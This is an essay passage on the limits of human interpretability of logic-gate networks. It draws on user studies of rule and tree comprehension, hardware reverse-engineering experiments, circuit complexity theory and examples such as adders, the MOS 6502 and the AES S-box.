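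### Longer rules, deeper trees and better layouts

In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand. Several researchers have since tested this and found that size does matter, though less simply than a gate count would suggest.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules about which meals or medicines to recommend to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A typical line might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding when it is sunny, wants spices. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by answering practice questions correctly. They varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of foods or medicines on each line, the number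 of new concepts the rules introduced, and how often a condition reappeared.

Among people who answered correctly, each additional line added about one second to response time, and each new concept added about six. Repeating conditions had no reliable effect. None of these changes significantly reduced accuracy, but this is only limited reassurance because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had already removed most of those who found the task difficult.

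The extra time each new concept takes matters for circuits, because every gate produces an intermediate result that later gates use. At six seconds each, 48,000 gates would take a reader 80 hours, not counting the time needed to work out what the gates do together. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiments tested at most five concepts.

When a combination of conditions came up repeatedly, Lage and colleagues either gave it a name and defined it on a separate line or wrote it out in full each time. Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the names. The researchers suggest that the additional lines may have made the rules harder to scan. People also saw each set of rules only once, so they had little chance to benefit from learning a name. A person studying one circuit for a week would have more chance to do so.

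Here too, participants were significantly less accurate when asked whether changing one fact about an alien would change the answer than when they only had to apply the rules.

A large decision tree can be easy to use if the branch a person needs is short, because the length of that branch may matter more than the tree's total size. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues collected 69 people's answers to 98 questions about trees that varied in depth, number of final branches and number of options at each split. The most important factor was how deep into the tree a person had to go to answer the question, which researchers had usually overlooked.

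The closest thing to a short branch in a logic-gate network is a single final gate and the gates that feed it, which a reader can pick out from the rest. In a six-layer network, this fragment has at most 63 gates. Piltaver's result suggests that its size predicts the difficulty of a question about it better than the size of the whole network does. However, the network's answer depends on thousands of these fragments.

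Presentation also affects how well people follow logic. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people the same kind of credit-scoring model as a table, a tree or a list of rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) summarizes the results: people did best with tables and took longer over more complex tasks. Other researchers have found trees better than tables for other tasks, so no single format is best for every task.

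Yuan and colleagues changed only the layout of the rules. Lining up the conditions in columns, with one for age and another for weight, made people much faster without reducing their accuracy. They also remark that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting. If layout has such a large effect, any limit measured in gates will depend on how someone draws the circuit.

Other figures come from explanations that list named concepts, such as the things in a photograph that led a model to its answer. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people were most accurate with at most 8 concepts per explanation. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and the researchers recommended a strict maximum of 32. These limits apply to a list of named things that a person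 reads in one go. In a logic-gate network, the corresponding items would be named signals, but most wires don't have names.

Some evidence appears to conflict with this. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules a computer had learned in four subject areas. They found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two areas people preferred longer ones.

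However, the participants were judging plausibility, meaning how convincing a rule was as an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish this from comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but implausible. People may find a longer rule more convincing because it mentions more things that seem relevant. Kliegr and colleagues add that a person who finds a rule plausible has in many cases misunderstood it.

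So a preference for longer rules doesn't show that people can read larger circuits. Asking people which of two circuits seems more interpretable would be a poor test, because they might choose the bigger one and then fail to predict what it does.

### People reading circuits

Engineers sometimes have to work out what an unfamiliar chip does, for example to check whether its manufacturer has hidden something harmful in it. They photograph the chip, reconstruct a list of its gates and wires, called a netlist, and try to make sense of the list. This work, called hardware reverse engineering, is about as close as any established profession comes to reading a logic-gate network. In 2013, the psychologists Lee and Johnson-Laird published five laboratory experiments on a simpler version of the task, in which students worked out circuits controlling an electric light.

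More recent experiments use a computer game that Becker, Walendy and colleagues describe in *REVERSIM* (2023). They built it because experts are rarely available for research. The player sees a circuit diagram and has to set the switches so that the right outputs come on. People can play it with or without prior knowledge of circuits.

Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *I see an IC*, used the same game to study what people look at and think about while solving a circuit. They tracked the eye movements of 41 people and had them explain their reasoning, either during the task or afterwards. They wanted to test these methods, not to find a size limit. As background, they remark that people easily grasp single gates but combining several "quickly becomes a major challenge".

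Winning the game is only weak evidence that a player can read the circuit. The circuits in the eye-tracking experiment had three switches, and so eight possible settings, and players could try again after a wrong answer. Someone could win by trial and error, or by working backwards from one output, without learning the rule. Losing would be stronger evidence, because a person who can't find one suitable input to a circuit almost certainly can't state its rule.

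Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) tested people on a much larger circuit in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*. They gave eight cybersecurity students a netlist of 4,653 components with no names or marked modules, and asked them to remove a watermark hidden in it, a signature that proves who designed the circuit. All eight succeeded, taking 254 minutes on average, with a range of 169 to 398. An expert with five years of experience took 162 minutes.

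Only 54 of the components had anything to do with the watermark, and the students knew what to look for because they had a research paper describing how it worked. They searched with short programs, running an average of 117, and selected individual components by hand an average of 123 times, so a typical student looked directly at fewer than 3% of the circuit. They could find the watermark without knowing what the rest of the circuit did, so the result doesn't show that people can follow thousands of gates in an afternoon.

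The perfect success rate applies to a group that was also unusually capable. Twenty-two students volunteered for a 14-week training course, but five dropped out and three had incomplete data. The researchers chose the eight best of the remaining fourteen, all of whom had averaged above 95% on the training tasks.

The components also differed from two-input gates. Many were lookup tables with up to six inputs, each of which can replace several gates. Others stored bits from one moment to the next, which the gates in an ordinary logic-gate network don't do.

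Within this group, students with better working memory tended to finish sooner. On a standard test where 100 is average, the fastest student scored 126 and the slowest 108. The researchers treat this as a suggestion for further work because there were so few participants, one of whom did not take the test. The pattern would make sense, though, because even when paper and software store everything about a circuit, a person who can keep more of it in mind spends less time looking things up.

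*The Anatomy of Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Walendy, Rummel and colleagues, 2022) also reports on eight top students and one expert who removed a copyright-protection mechanism from a circuit. The researchers classified 2,445 log entries to build a detailed model of how people solve such problems, and found that two of the students were about as fast as the expert. The description matches the 2020 experiment so closely that the data probably come from the same sessions, and it would be unwise to count this as a second success.

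### From these experiments to trained networks

None of these studies gave people a trained logic-gate network. A direct test would use networks trained for the same task with, say, 10, 40, 160 and 640 active gates left after pruning. Readers would get paper and plenty of time. The experimenter would then take away the diagram, so that readers couldn't trace the gates, and ask them to predict the outputs for new inputs. No experiment like this seems to have been published, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

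A reasonable guess for now is that an untrained person with a few minutes and no software can follow tens of gates. This guess is based mainly on the suggested limit of 100 operations, which comes from neural networks and concerns tracing. These studies don't support a precise cut-off such as 50 gates.

A patient reader could probably do better than the participants in these experiments. Most were new to the task and had a financial reason to finish quickly, and none spent weeks on one circuit. Experiments on practice and teamwork could measure how much more logic people can follow, but those described here hardly tested either. The student engineers' 14 weeks of training evidently helped them find a watermark, but it is unclear whether it helped them read an unfamiliar rule.

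Trained networks may also be harder to follow than the circuits in these experiments. A person designed the game's puzzles for other people to solve, whereas the usual training method wires gates at random and does nothing to make the intermediate signals meaningful to a reader. Someone who can solve one of these puzzles might be unable to state the rule of an equally small fragment from a digit network, especially if the fragment has 16 inputs instead of three, too many for trying every combination by hand.

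Premise 3 therefore holds, but the limit is not a fixed number of gates. A person can take in only about four interacting things at once and has limited time. The size of the circuit they can read within those limits depends on whether they can find pieces small enough to understand separately, and on how much work it then takes to combine them.

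## Why the work of reading grows faster than the number of gates

Premise 2 was that reading a circuit takes more work as the number of gates grows. How fast the work grows depends on the task. The length of a written list of the gates grows roughly in proportion to their number. Working out what the gates compute together can get harder much faster. For some questions about a whole circuit, such as whether it can ever output a 1, nobody knows a method that is fast for every circuit.

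### Writing the circuit down

To write down a gate exactly, a person has to record which of the sixteen rules it applies and which two wires feed it. Picking one rule out of sixteen takes 4 bits. Picking one source out of *w* takes log₂ *w* bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single it out, and every gate has two sources:

$$\text{bits per gate} = 4 + 2\log_2 w$$

The larger of the two MNIST networks that Petersen and colleagues trained in 2022 has 384,000 gates, in six layers of 64,000. Identifying one of the 64,000 gates in the previous layer takes about 16 bits, so describing a gate takes about 36 bits, 32 for its two inputs and 4 for its function. That gives about 14 million bits for the whole network, though the exact total is nearer 13 million because the first layer draws on only a few hundred pixels. The smaller network has 48,000 gates in layers of 8,000, which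 by the same formula takes about 30 bits a gate and 1.4 million bits in total. The larger network therefore has 8 times as many gates but a description nearly 10 times as long.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of tasks from typing to Tetris and concluded that people process about 10 bits per second. At that rate, reading the list of 14 million bits once would take about 16 days without a break, or 3.6 seconds per gate.

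The rate varies with the task. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read English at 28 to 45 bits per second, which would reduce the time to between three and a half and six days, and memorize binary digits at 4.9 bits per second, which would increase it to a month. The slower rate seems more relevant here because random wiring lacks the predictability of English, in which each character carries only about one bit. Expert typists also slow down sharply when the characters are random. The record holder for memorizing binary digits recalled 1,467 of them after five minutes of study, enough to specify about 40 gates.

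Some neuroscientists dispute the figure of 10 bits per second because it seems to leave out the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar (2026) accept that objection in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, but argue that the limit does apply to reading and deliberate thought, which are what matter for understanding circuits.

A more serious problem is that a person can take in a list without understanding it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task, such as which character a typist enters next. Someone could copy out all 384,000 gates at this rate and learn nothing about how the network recognizes a seven. The 320-gate adder takes about 7,000 bits to write down, but knowing that it adds is enough to predict every output.

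Description length also depends on what the reader already has. Petersen and colleagues point out that a random number generator chose the wiring, so a computer can recreate it from the generator's seed, its starting number. The computer then needs to store only 4 bits per gate, or 188 kilobytes for the whole network. This is about a ninth of the 14 million bits, but learning the seed does not make the network nine times easier to understand.

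The training program, its seed and the public MNIST images together describe the network completely, because running the program again on a computer that repeats its arithmetic exactly would produce the same gates. This description is faithful, and short for anyone who already has the images, but it is useless to a reader who can't run the program in their head. Premise 4, that no much shorter faithful description of the circuit exists, is only interesting if it means a description that a person can use.

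### Combining the gates

The number of input bits that a gate can depend on doubles with each layer. At depth *d* the limit is 2^*d*, so the final gate in a six-layer network can depend on 64 bits. A complete table of the rule for a gate at that limit needs a row for every combination of those bits, which makes 2 to the power 2^*d* rows.

| Depth | Gates involved, at most | Input bits, at most | Rows in the truth table |
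|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | 18 billion billion |

Each new layer roughly doubles the number of gates but squares the number of rows in the truth table. A person could trace one input through the 63 gates in the last line in about five minutes, but a computer checking a billion rows per second would need 585 years to check the whole table.

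These figures are upper limits. Trained networks often stay below them because pass-throughs don't add inputs and two branches may lead back to the same pixel. Networks with random wiring are also usually shallow. Petersen and colleagues used between four and eight layers, and An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, found that more layers did not help such networks. Accuracy on MNIST was 97.3% with 6 layers and 97.1% with 100.

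An and colleagues attribute the problem to random wiring. In a deep network wired this way, a gate near the input feeds nearly every final gate, so it receives many conflicting signals during training. The circuits a reader would trace from different final gates therefore overlap heavily, and the same early gate belongs to thousands of them.

Their alternative gives each final gate a private chain. Every gate in the chain takes one input from the gate directly below it and the other from the original picture:

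$$h_\ell = g_\ell(h_{\ell-1},\, x_{b_\ell})$$

Here *h*_ℓ is the chain's value at layer ℓ, *g*_ℓ is the gate there, and *x* with the index *b*_ℓ is the bit of the picture that this gate reads. Each layer can add only one new input bit, so a final gate in a 100-layer network depends on at most 101 bits. An and colleagues found that in one such circuit, trained on small colour photographs, 88.4% of the gates only pass on the value from below and 11.4% combine it with a bit from the picture. In a typical chain of 100 gates, therefore, only about a dozen do more than pass on a value.

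Someone could follow such a chain from bottom to top while remembering only one bit, as they could when checking whether a row of bits has an odd number of ones. Yet a 100-layer network with 12,000 chains has 1.2 million gates, about three times as many as the larger MNIST network. Ranking the two by gate count would make the chain network look harder to read, even though its fragments are simpler.

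The chains didn't reduce accuracy either. At this size, the network classified 56.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 48.7% for one with random wiring. An and colleagues wanted deeper networks to train better and did not test whether people could read them. A reader would still have to understand how the votes of thousands of chains combine.

### Why flat rules can explode

Truth tables are clumsy, so people more often state a rule by listing the situations in which the answer is yes. The clinic's rule becomes "refer patients who are over 50 and smoke, or are over 50 and have high blood pressure, or smoke and have high blood pressure". Written this way, a rule is an OR of several AND-terms, each using only inputs. A reader can check any term without knowing the others and has no intermediate signals to track.

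A flat rule works well for the clinic, where three terms replace four gates, but much worse for parity. The parity of 20 bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. 19 XOR gates can compute it, but a flat rule for it takes 524,288 AND-terms.

To see why, suppose a term left out one bit, say the seventh. The term would then hold for two inputs that differ only in that bit. One of them has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, so the rule would be wrong about one of them. Every term must therefore mention all 20 bits, so it covers exactly one input. Half of the 2²⁰ inputs have an odd number of ones, and each of those needs its own term.

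The circuit avoids this by reusing intermediate results. XOR written with AND, OR and NOT is

(x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)

and it mentions both x and y twice. In a circuit that costs almost nothing, because a wire can branch and carry the same value to two places. But if x is itself the result of earlier gates, and the reader wants a formula that mentions only inputs, they have to write out everything behind x twice. Whatever lies behind those gates then appears four times, then eight, and so on.

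How long the expression gets depends on the order of the gates. If the circuit brings in one bit at a time, each of the 19 XORs doubles the length of everything before it. If it instead combines the bits in pairs, then pairs up the results until one is left, the longest path has only five gates, so there are far fewer doublings.

| Parity of 20 bits, written as | Length |
|---|---|
| XOR gates | 19 gates |
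| AND gates with free NOTs, reusing results | 57 gates |
| One formula without reuse, bits combined in pairs | 448 mentions of an input |
| One formula without reuse, one bit at a time | 1,572,862 mentions |
| A flat list of AND-terms | 10,485,760 mentions, in 524,288 terms |
| English | "an odd number of ones" |

All six describe the same function. The English version is the shortest because readers already know the concept "odd", and someone who didn't would have to use one of the others.

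Trained networks can learn to use XOR, the gate that parity is built from. When Petersen and colleagues counted the gates in a four-layer network for colour photographs, XOR and its opposite were the most common types in the last layer. The first layer had more gates of the AND and OR kinds, and the middle layers had many pass-throughs. A final gate in this network depends on at most 16 inputs, so its flat rule has at most 32,768 terms, and the pass-throughs should keep most rules well below that.

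Mathematics grows in a similar way. A mathematician defines a term, uses it to define another, and rarely goes back to first principles. Xie and Alanwar cite measurements from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, showing that fully expanded definitions grow exponentially longer with depth of nesting, while definitions that keep the names stay roughly the same length. *Compression is all you need* (2026) notes that removing a named element from such a library leaves the expanded lengths unchanged but makes the unexpanded ones longer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives the simpler example of ordinary numerals. Writing a million as "the successor of the successor of …" takes a million steps, while place notation takes seven digits.

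This is partly good news for circuits, since it shows that people can cope with structures that would be hopelessly long if expanded. But Xie and Alanwar add that readers of the compressed form have to remember what the names mean. In a randomly wired network, most reused signals have no names. The reader can either expand them, which makes the description hopelessly long, or leave them as "the output of gate 31,207" and try to remember what that gate does.

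### Questions about the whole circuit

A person reading a circuit usually wants to know something about all its possible inputs. They might ask whether it refers any patient under 50 (a question computer scientists call satisfiability), whether it computes the rule its designers intended (equivalence), or whether a smaller circuit could do the same job (minimization).

**Satisfiability** asks whether any input makes a circuit output 1. Checking a suggested input takes only one pass through the gates, but finding one that works may be hard because *n* input bits have 2^*n* combinations.

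Working upwards instead, noting for each gate whether it can be 0 and whether it can be 1, works only if every input and every gate feeds just one other gate. It fails once wires branch, as in the one-bit adder, where y and z both depend on *a* and *b* and can each be 1, but never at the same time. Reusing inputs and gates keeps the circuit short, but readers then can't judge the branches separately.

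*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the similar example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is simple, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying all the groups. Theorists have shown that a fast method for satisfiability, this problem or any of tens of thousands of others would give a fast method for all of them. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe there is none.

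Two circuits are **equivalent** if they give the same output for every input. Checking this can be turned into a satisfiability problem by feeding both circuits the same input and joining their outputs with an XOR. If any input makes the XOR output 1, the circuits are not equivalent.

To be certain that a circuit computes "at least two out of three", or that it adds, a reader has to show that it matches that rule for every input, which is an equivalence question. A single failing input proves a reading wrong, but a correct reading may have no equally short proof. Testing a 64-bit adder on a million random sums would make most people confident, but it would cover a tiny share of the 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of numbers, and a circuit designed to give a wrong answer for just one pair would almost certainly pass.

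**Minimization** means finding the smallest circuit that computes the same function as a given one. It is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a circuit that can never output 1 minimizes to the constant 0, so a fast method for minimizing circuits would also quickly determine whether a circuit can ever output 1. Brute-force search is infeasible even at small sizes. By the formula for description length, there are about 10⁸² ways to specify 20 gates on 20 inputs, and the search would also have to check each candidate for equivalence.

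The synthesis software that shrank the large MNIST network to about 700,000 gates therefore relied on shortcuts, and nobody knows whether the smallest equivalent circuit is nearly that large or a hundred times smaller.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these results concern the worst case. They mean that nobody has a method that is fast for every circuit, but most circuits could still be easy. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow says that experts' failure to solve a problem is no longer a reason to give up, since good tools now solve many practical cases of satisfiability.

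Kresse and colleagues, for example, have already used a SAT solver to find duplicate gates in trained logic-gate networks. Questions about a single final gate should also be manageable in a network with only six layers, because at most 63 gates are involved. The solver tries out values, and when they lead to a contradiction, it identifies the combination that caused it and rules that combination out everywhere else. It therefore doesn't have to go through all 18 billion billion rows of the truth table.

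Questions about the network's answer are less promising because they involve every final gate and the circuit that counts the votes. Adding up thousands of votes makes branches of the circuit depend heavily on one another, and this dependence makes satisfiability hard. The XORs that Petersen and colleagues found in the last layer won't help either, because ordinary SAT solvers are known to handle long chains of XORs poorly. The same difficulties affect the search for a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. None of this proves that a solver would fail on a particular network, which can only be learned by running it.

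Theory has also changed recently without much effect on practice. Many theorists used to assume the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the worst cases of satisfiability take exponentially long and is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. An algorithm has now refuted it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow nevertheless predicts that no version of this algorithm will ever beat the method that SAT solvers already use. Basu and Sabin similarly say that a proof of P = NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

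Problems that are hard for machines in general are not always as hard for human readers. Fortnow mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can answer any interesting question about what an arbitrary computer program does. Circuits face no barrier that strong, since trying every input would eventually work. Yet programmers have mostly known how well-designed programs work, or at least how they were supposed to work, because another person wrote them with a purpose in mind and arranged them accordingly. So worst-case theorems don't rule out reading a large circuit, but people usually get around them by relying on its design, and a randomly wired network has very little design to rely on.

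### Shannon's counting argument

In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that almost all functions of *n* bits need about 2^*n*/*n* gates, however the circuit is designed. For most functions, then, a circuit too large to read has no much shorter description, at least in the form of another circuit.

The proof compares two counts. A truth table for *n* bits has 2^*n* rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 2^*n* different functions. For two bits that gives the sixteen gates, and for 20 bits it gives 2 to the power 1,048,576. On the other side, a circuit of *s* gates takes at most *s*(4 + 2 log₂(*n* + *s*)) bits to write down, since each gate can draw on the *n* inputs and the other gates. The number of such circuits is at most 2 to that power. Each circuit computes only one function, so *s* gates can't be enough for every function unless

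$$s\,\bigl(4 + 2\log_2(n+s)\bigr) \ge 2^n$$

For 20 bits, this means some functions need at least 31,000 gates. The estimate is low because it counts each circuit once for every way of numbering its gates. Correcting for that raises it to about 50,000, close to Shannon's figure of 2²⁰/20, or about 52,000.

The same count shows how few functions of 20 bits have small circuits. Specifying a circuit of 25,000 gates takes at most about 830,000 bits, which is 218,000 fewer than it takes to specify an arbitrary function of 20 bits. So at most one function in 2 to the power 218,000 has a circuit that small. Parity, which takes 19 gates, is one of these rare functions.

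This is weaker support for premise 4 than it looks, because it concerns functions picked at random, and training does not pick at random. A typical function of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture would need about 10²³³ gates, more than any computer could store. Any function that a network of 384,000 gates can compute is an extreme exception, because 14 million bits are enough to describe it. We can't infer that it has no shorter description just because typical functions have none.

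We also can't infer that the network has a short description. English carries about one bit per character, so 3,000-character pages can describe at most about 2 to the power 3,000 different functions, and a similar limit applies in any language. With the wiring fixed, there are 2 to the power 1,536,000 ways to choose the gates in the larger MNIST network. Many of those choices compute the same function, but unless the duplication is enormous, nearly all of them compute something that no page of English describes exactly. The trained network would then have an exact one-page description only if training found one of the exceptions.

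Proving that a particular function has no small circuit is also very difficult, because Shannon's argument shows that such functions are common without identifying any. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of this kind for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that circuits for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's width. A matching proof for logic gates and satisfiability would settle P versus NP. OpenAI's October release of solutions to 372 open problems brought that no closer, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). So even if a trained network had no much smaller equivalent, researchers probably couldn't prove it.

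*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* draws a similar contrast, in which layers of definitions can exponentially shorten the mathematics people do, while mathematics in general allows much less compression. One natural explanation is that people look for the parts they can compress and leave the rest alone. The usual training method for logic-gate networks, however, rewards only correct answers on the training pictures, so a network that gets them right through thousands of unrelated coincidences scores as well as one that a person could explain.

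## How structure and names change what can be read at a given size

Premise 4 was that a circuit has no faithful description much shorter than its list of gates. The 320-gate adder is a counterexample. But a short description only helps people who can find it, and whether they can depends on how the gates are arranged and whether the wires have names. Some circuits with thousands of parts are easier to understand than others with a few dozen.

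### Eight copies of one module

An 8-bit adder, which adds two numbers between 0 and 255, can be built from eight copies of the five-gate adder. Listing its 40 gates one at a time takes about 630 bits by the formula for description length. A reader who notices the repetition needs only the five gates of one copy, about 50 bits, and a sentence on how the copies connect. A 64-bit adder has eight times as many gates, but its description differs only in the number of copies.

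The repetition also makes it easy to prove that the circuit adds. The eight rows of the one-bit adder's truth table show that every copy obeys the equation

$$a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_{i+1}$$

Here a_i and b_i are the two digits in column *i*, c_i is the carry coming in, s_i is the sum digit and c_{i+1} is the carry going out. A digit in column *i* is worth 2^*i*, so the reader multiplies each equation by 2^*i* and adds up all eight. Each carry between two columns then appears on both sides with the same weight and cancels, which leaves

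$$A + B + c_0 = S + 256\,c_8$$

where A and B are the two numbers and S is the eight-digit result. Checking eight rows is therefore enough to cover all 131,072 combinations of the 17 input bits.

This works because the one-bit adder is a module, a group of gates that does one describable job and that a reader can treat as a single part. Three wires go in and two come out, each carrying a digit. No gate outside the adder uses its intermediate values x, y and z, so once readers have checked the module, they only need to remember that it adds three bits. If a gate in the next column used z, they would also have to remember what z meant.

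Dividing a circuit into modules doesn't have to add gates. With no carry coming in, the first column of the 8-bit adder needs only two gates, which brings the total down to 37. Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov (2025) note in *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* that this is provably the fewest two-input gates that can add two 8-bit numbers.

### A processor with 3,510 transistors

People can understand chips much bigger than an adder because modules can contain smaller modules. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) discusses the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up gates. Each gate takes a few, so the chip probably has somewhat over a thousand gates, compared with 18,000 in one of the smaller digit networks.

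The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, and a decoder converts it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. The arithmetic unit does the addition, and the result goes to memory or to a register, which stores a single byte. This explanation involves a handful of modules and no transistors. Anyone who wants to know how the arithmetic unit adds can look inside it and find a byte-wide adder, which is made of one-bit adders, which are made of gates. Each level has only a few kinds of part, so the reader can stay within the limit of about four interacting things. Most computer science undergraduates learn about processors this way.

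Programmers need even less, because they can predict what the chip will do from a list of its instructions. But the list is incomplete. An instruction code is one byte, so there are 256 possible codes, and the manual defined only 151 of them. The chip also responds to the other 105, in ways its designers had not planned. To learn what one of those codes does, someone would have to try it or go back to the transistors.

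Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would lead to this kind of understanding. They had a complete wiring diagram, which hobbyists had made by photographing the chip, and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor. They recorded the chip's activity as it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed the recordings as if they had come from an animal.

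| Method | Result | What the method missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one game | The transistors do general jobs, such as adding, that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The five examples shown are not directly involved in setting the brightness |
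| Compare pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, as if they were independent | Larger groups are strongly coordinated |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also influences the registers, but the method found no sign of this in Pitfall |
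| Summarize all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes an instruction |

Several of these results are correct but limited, and none of the methods recovered the hierarchy of modules. More data would have helped little, because the researchers already had the state of every wire.

The experiment is weaker evidence against reading circuits than it may appear. Jonas and Kording ran the standard methods without adapting them to a chip, and covered only the start of three games. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also think that someone who knew about binary numbers and looked for an adder might find one. Engineers look for known parts in this way, and the reverse-engineering experiments suggest that it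 can work.

Researchers studying a logic-gate network could easily repeat the mistake about games. If deleting a gate near the input makes the network worse only at recognizing sevens, they might call that gate a seven detector, when it could be computing something general that happens to matter only for the sevens in the test.

### How saving gates breaks up modules

An engineer could build a circuit that counts how many of five bits are 1 from two one-bit adders and a half adder, a two-gate module that adds two bits. The first adder takes three of the bits. The second takes the resulting sum digit and the remaining two bits. Each adder also produces a carry worth 2, and the half adder adds the two carries. The circuit has 12 gates, and a reader can follow it in three steps.

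Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin (2021), in *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement*, wrote a program that tries to reduce the number of gates in circuits like this. Searching for the smallest possible circuit all at once is infeasible from about 13 gates upwards, so the program takes small groups of gates and uses a SAT solver to check whether fewer gates could do the same job as each group. It reduced the five-bit counter to 11 gates in about seven seconds.

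The smaller version saves gates by sending different values along its wires. In the modular version, the adders pass on their two carries, *p* and *q*. The corresponding part of the smaller version passes on *p* and *p* XOR *q*. The circuit needs *p* XOR *q* anyway for one of its output digits, and computing it directly takes fewer gates than producing *q* first. But a reader who expects two carries will find one carry and a wire that indicates whether the two carries differ.

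Goncharov and colleagues apply the same trick to larger counts. For 16 bits, merging the usual modules reduces the number of gates from 63 to 59, and for very long inputs the saving approaches 10%. The merged blocks are still modules, because a reader who learns the code for the pairs of wires can treat each block as a single part, although its function takes a more complicated sentence to describe.

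The vote counter in a logic-gate network does the same job on a larger scale. A counter for 1,000 final gates takes just under 5,000 gates when built from the usual modules, and a reader can summarize all of them as "it counts the ones".

Boyar, Matthews and Peralta (2013), in *Logic Minimization Techniques with Applications to Cryptology*, describe another way to save gates. Suppose a circuit made only of XORs has to produce four outputs:

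1. x₁ XOR x₂
2. x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃
3. x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ XOR x₄
4. x₂ XOR x₃ XOR x₄

The first three outputs take one gate each, since each adds one bit to the output before it. The fourth takes two more gates if the circuit doesn't repeat a bit, but only one if it XORs the third output with x₁ again, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Someone who traced the wires back from the fourth output would then find x₁ among its inputs, although x₁ has no effect on it.

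Even circuits with the same number of gates can need different explanations. Boyar and colleagues print two four-gate circuits for "at least two out of three". One is the clinic's circuit with its final OR replaced by an XOR. The other is

b XOR ((a XOR b) AND (b XOR c))

This circuit starts with *b* and flips it if both *a* and *c* differ from it. In the clinic, that would mean using whether the patient smokes as the answer unless age and blood pressure both indicate the opposite. This explains the rule well, but no part of it corresponds to "over 50 and smokes", which gate y computed. Boyar and colleagues remark that it is not obvious how a program could turn one of these circuits into the other.

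### A circuit of 115 gates that hides a one-line rule

Boyar and colleagues' main example is the S-box from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method. The S-box replaces each byte with another according to a fixed rule. Their circuit for it has 115 gates: 32 ANDs and 83 XORs or XORs with the output flipped. Maximov and Ekdahl's *New Circuit Minimization Techniques for Smaller and Faster AES SBoxes* lists a later version with 113 gates and presents one with 102. The 102-gate count isn't directly comparable because it includes some multiplexers, which have three inputs.

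The rule behind the S-box fits on one line. One way of multiplying bytes gives every byte except 0 a reciprocal, a byte that multiplies with it to give 1. The S-box takes the reciprocal, leaving 0 as it is, then XORs together certain bits of the result and flips some of them. A specialist can predict every output from this description.

The gates are a much worse guide. Listing them takes about 2,060 bits by the formula for description length, while a table of all 256 outputs takes 2,048. The table is better for someone who only wants to predict outputs, because it is slightly shorter and requires no tracing. But it would be hard to discover from either that the circuit computes reciprocals.

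Engineers originally built the circuit in stages that followed the mathematics. The circuit first converts the byte to a different number system, as a pair of 4-bit numbers. It then computes the reciprocal of a 4-bit number, which is much simpler than computing that of a byte, uses it to find the reciprocal of the whole byte, and converts the result back. Someone who knows the method can treat each stage as a module.

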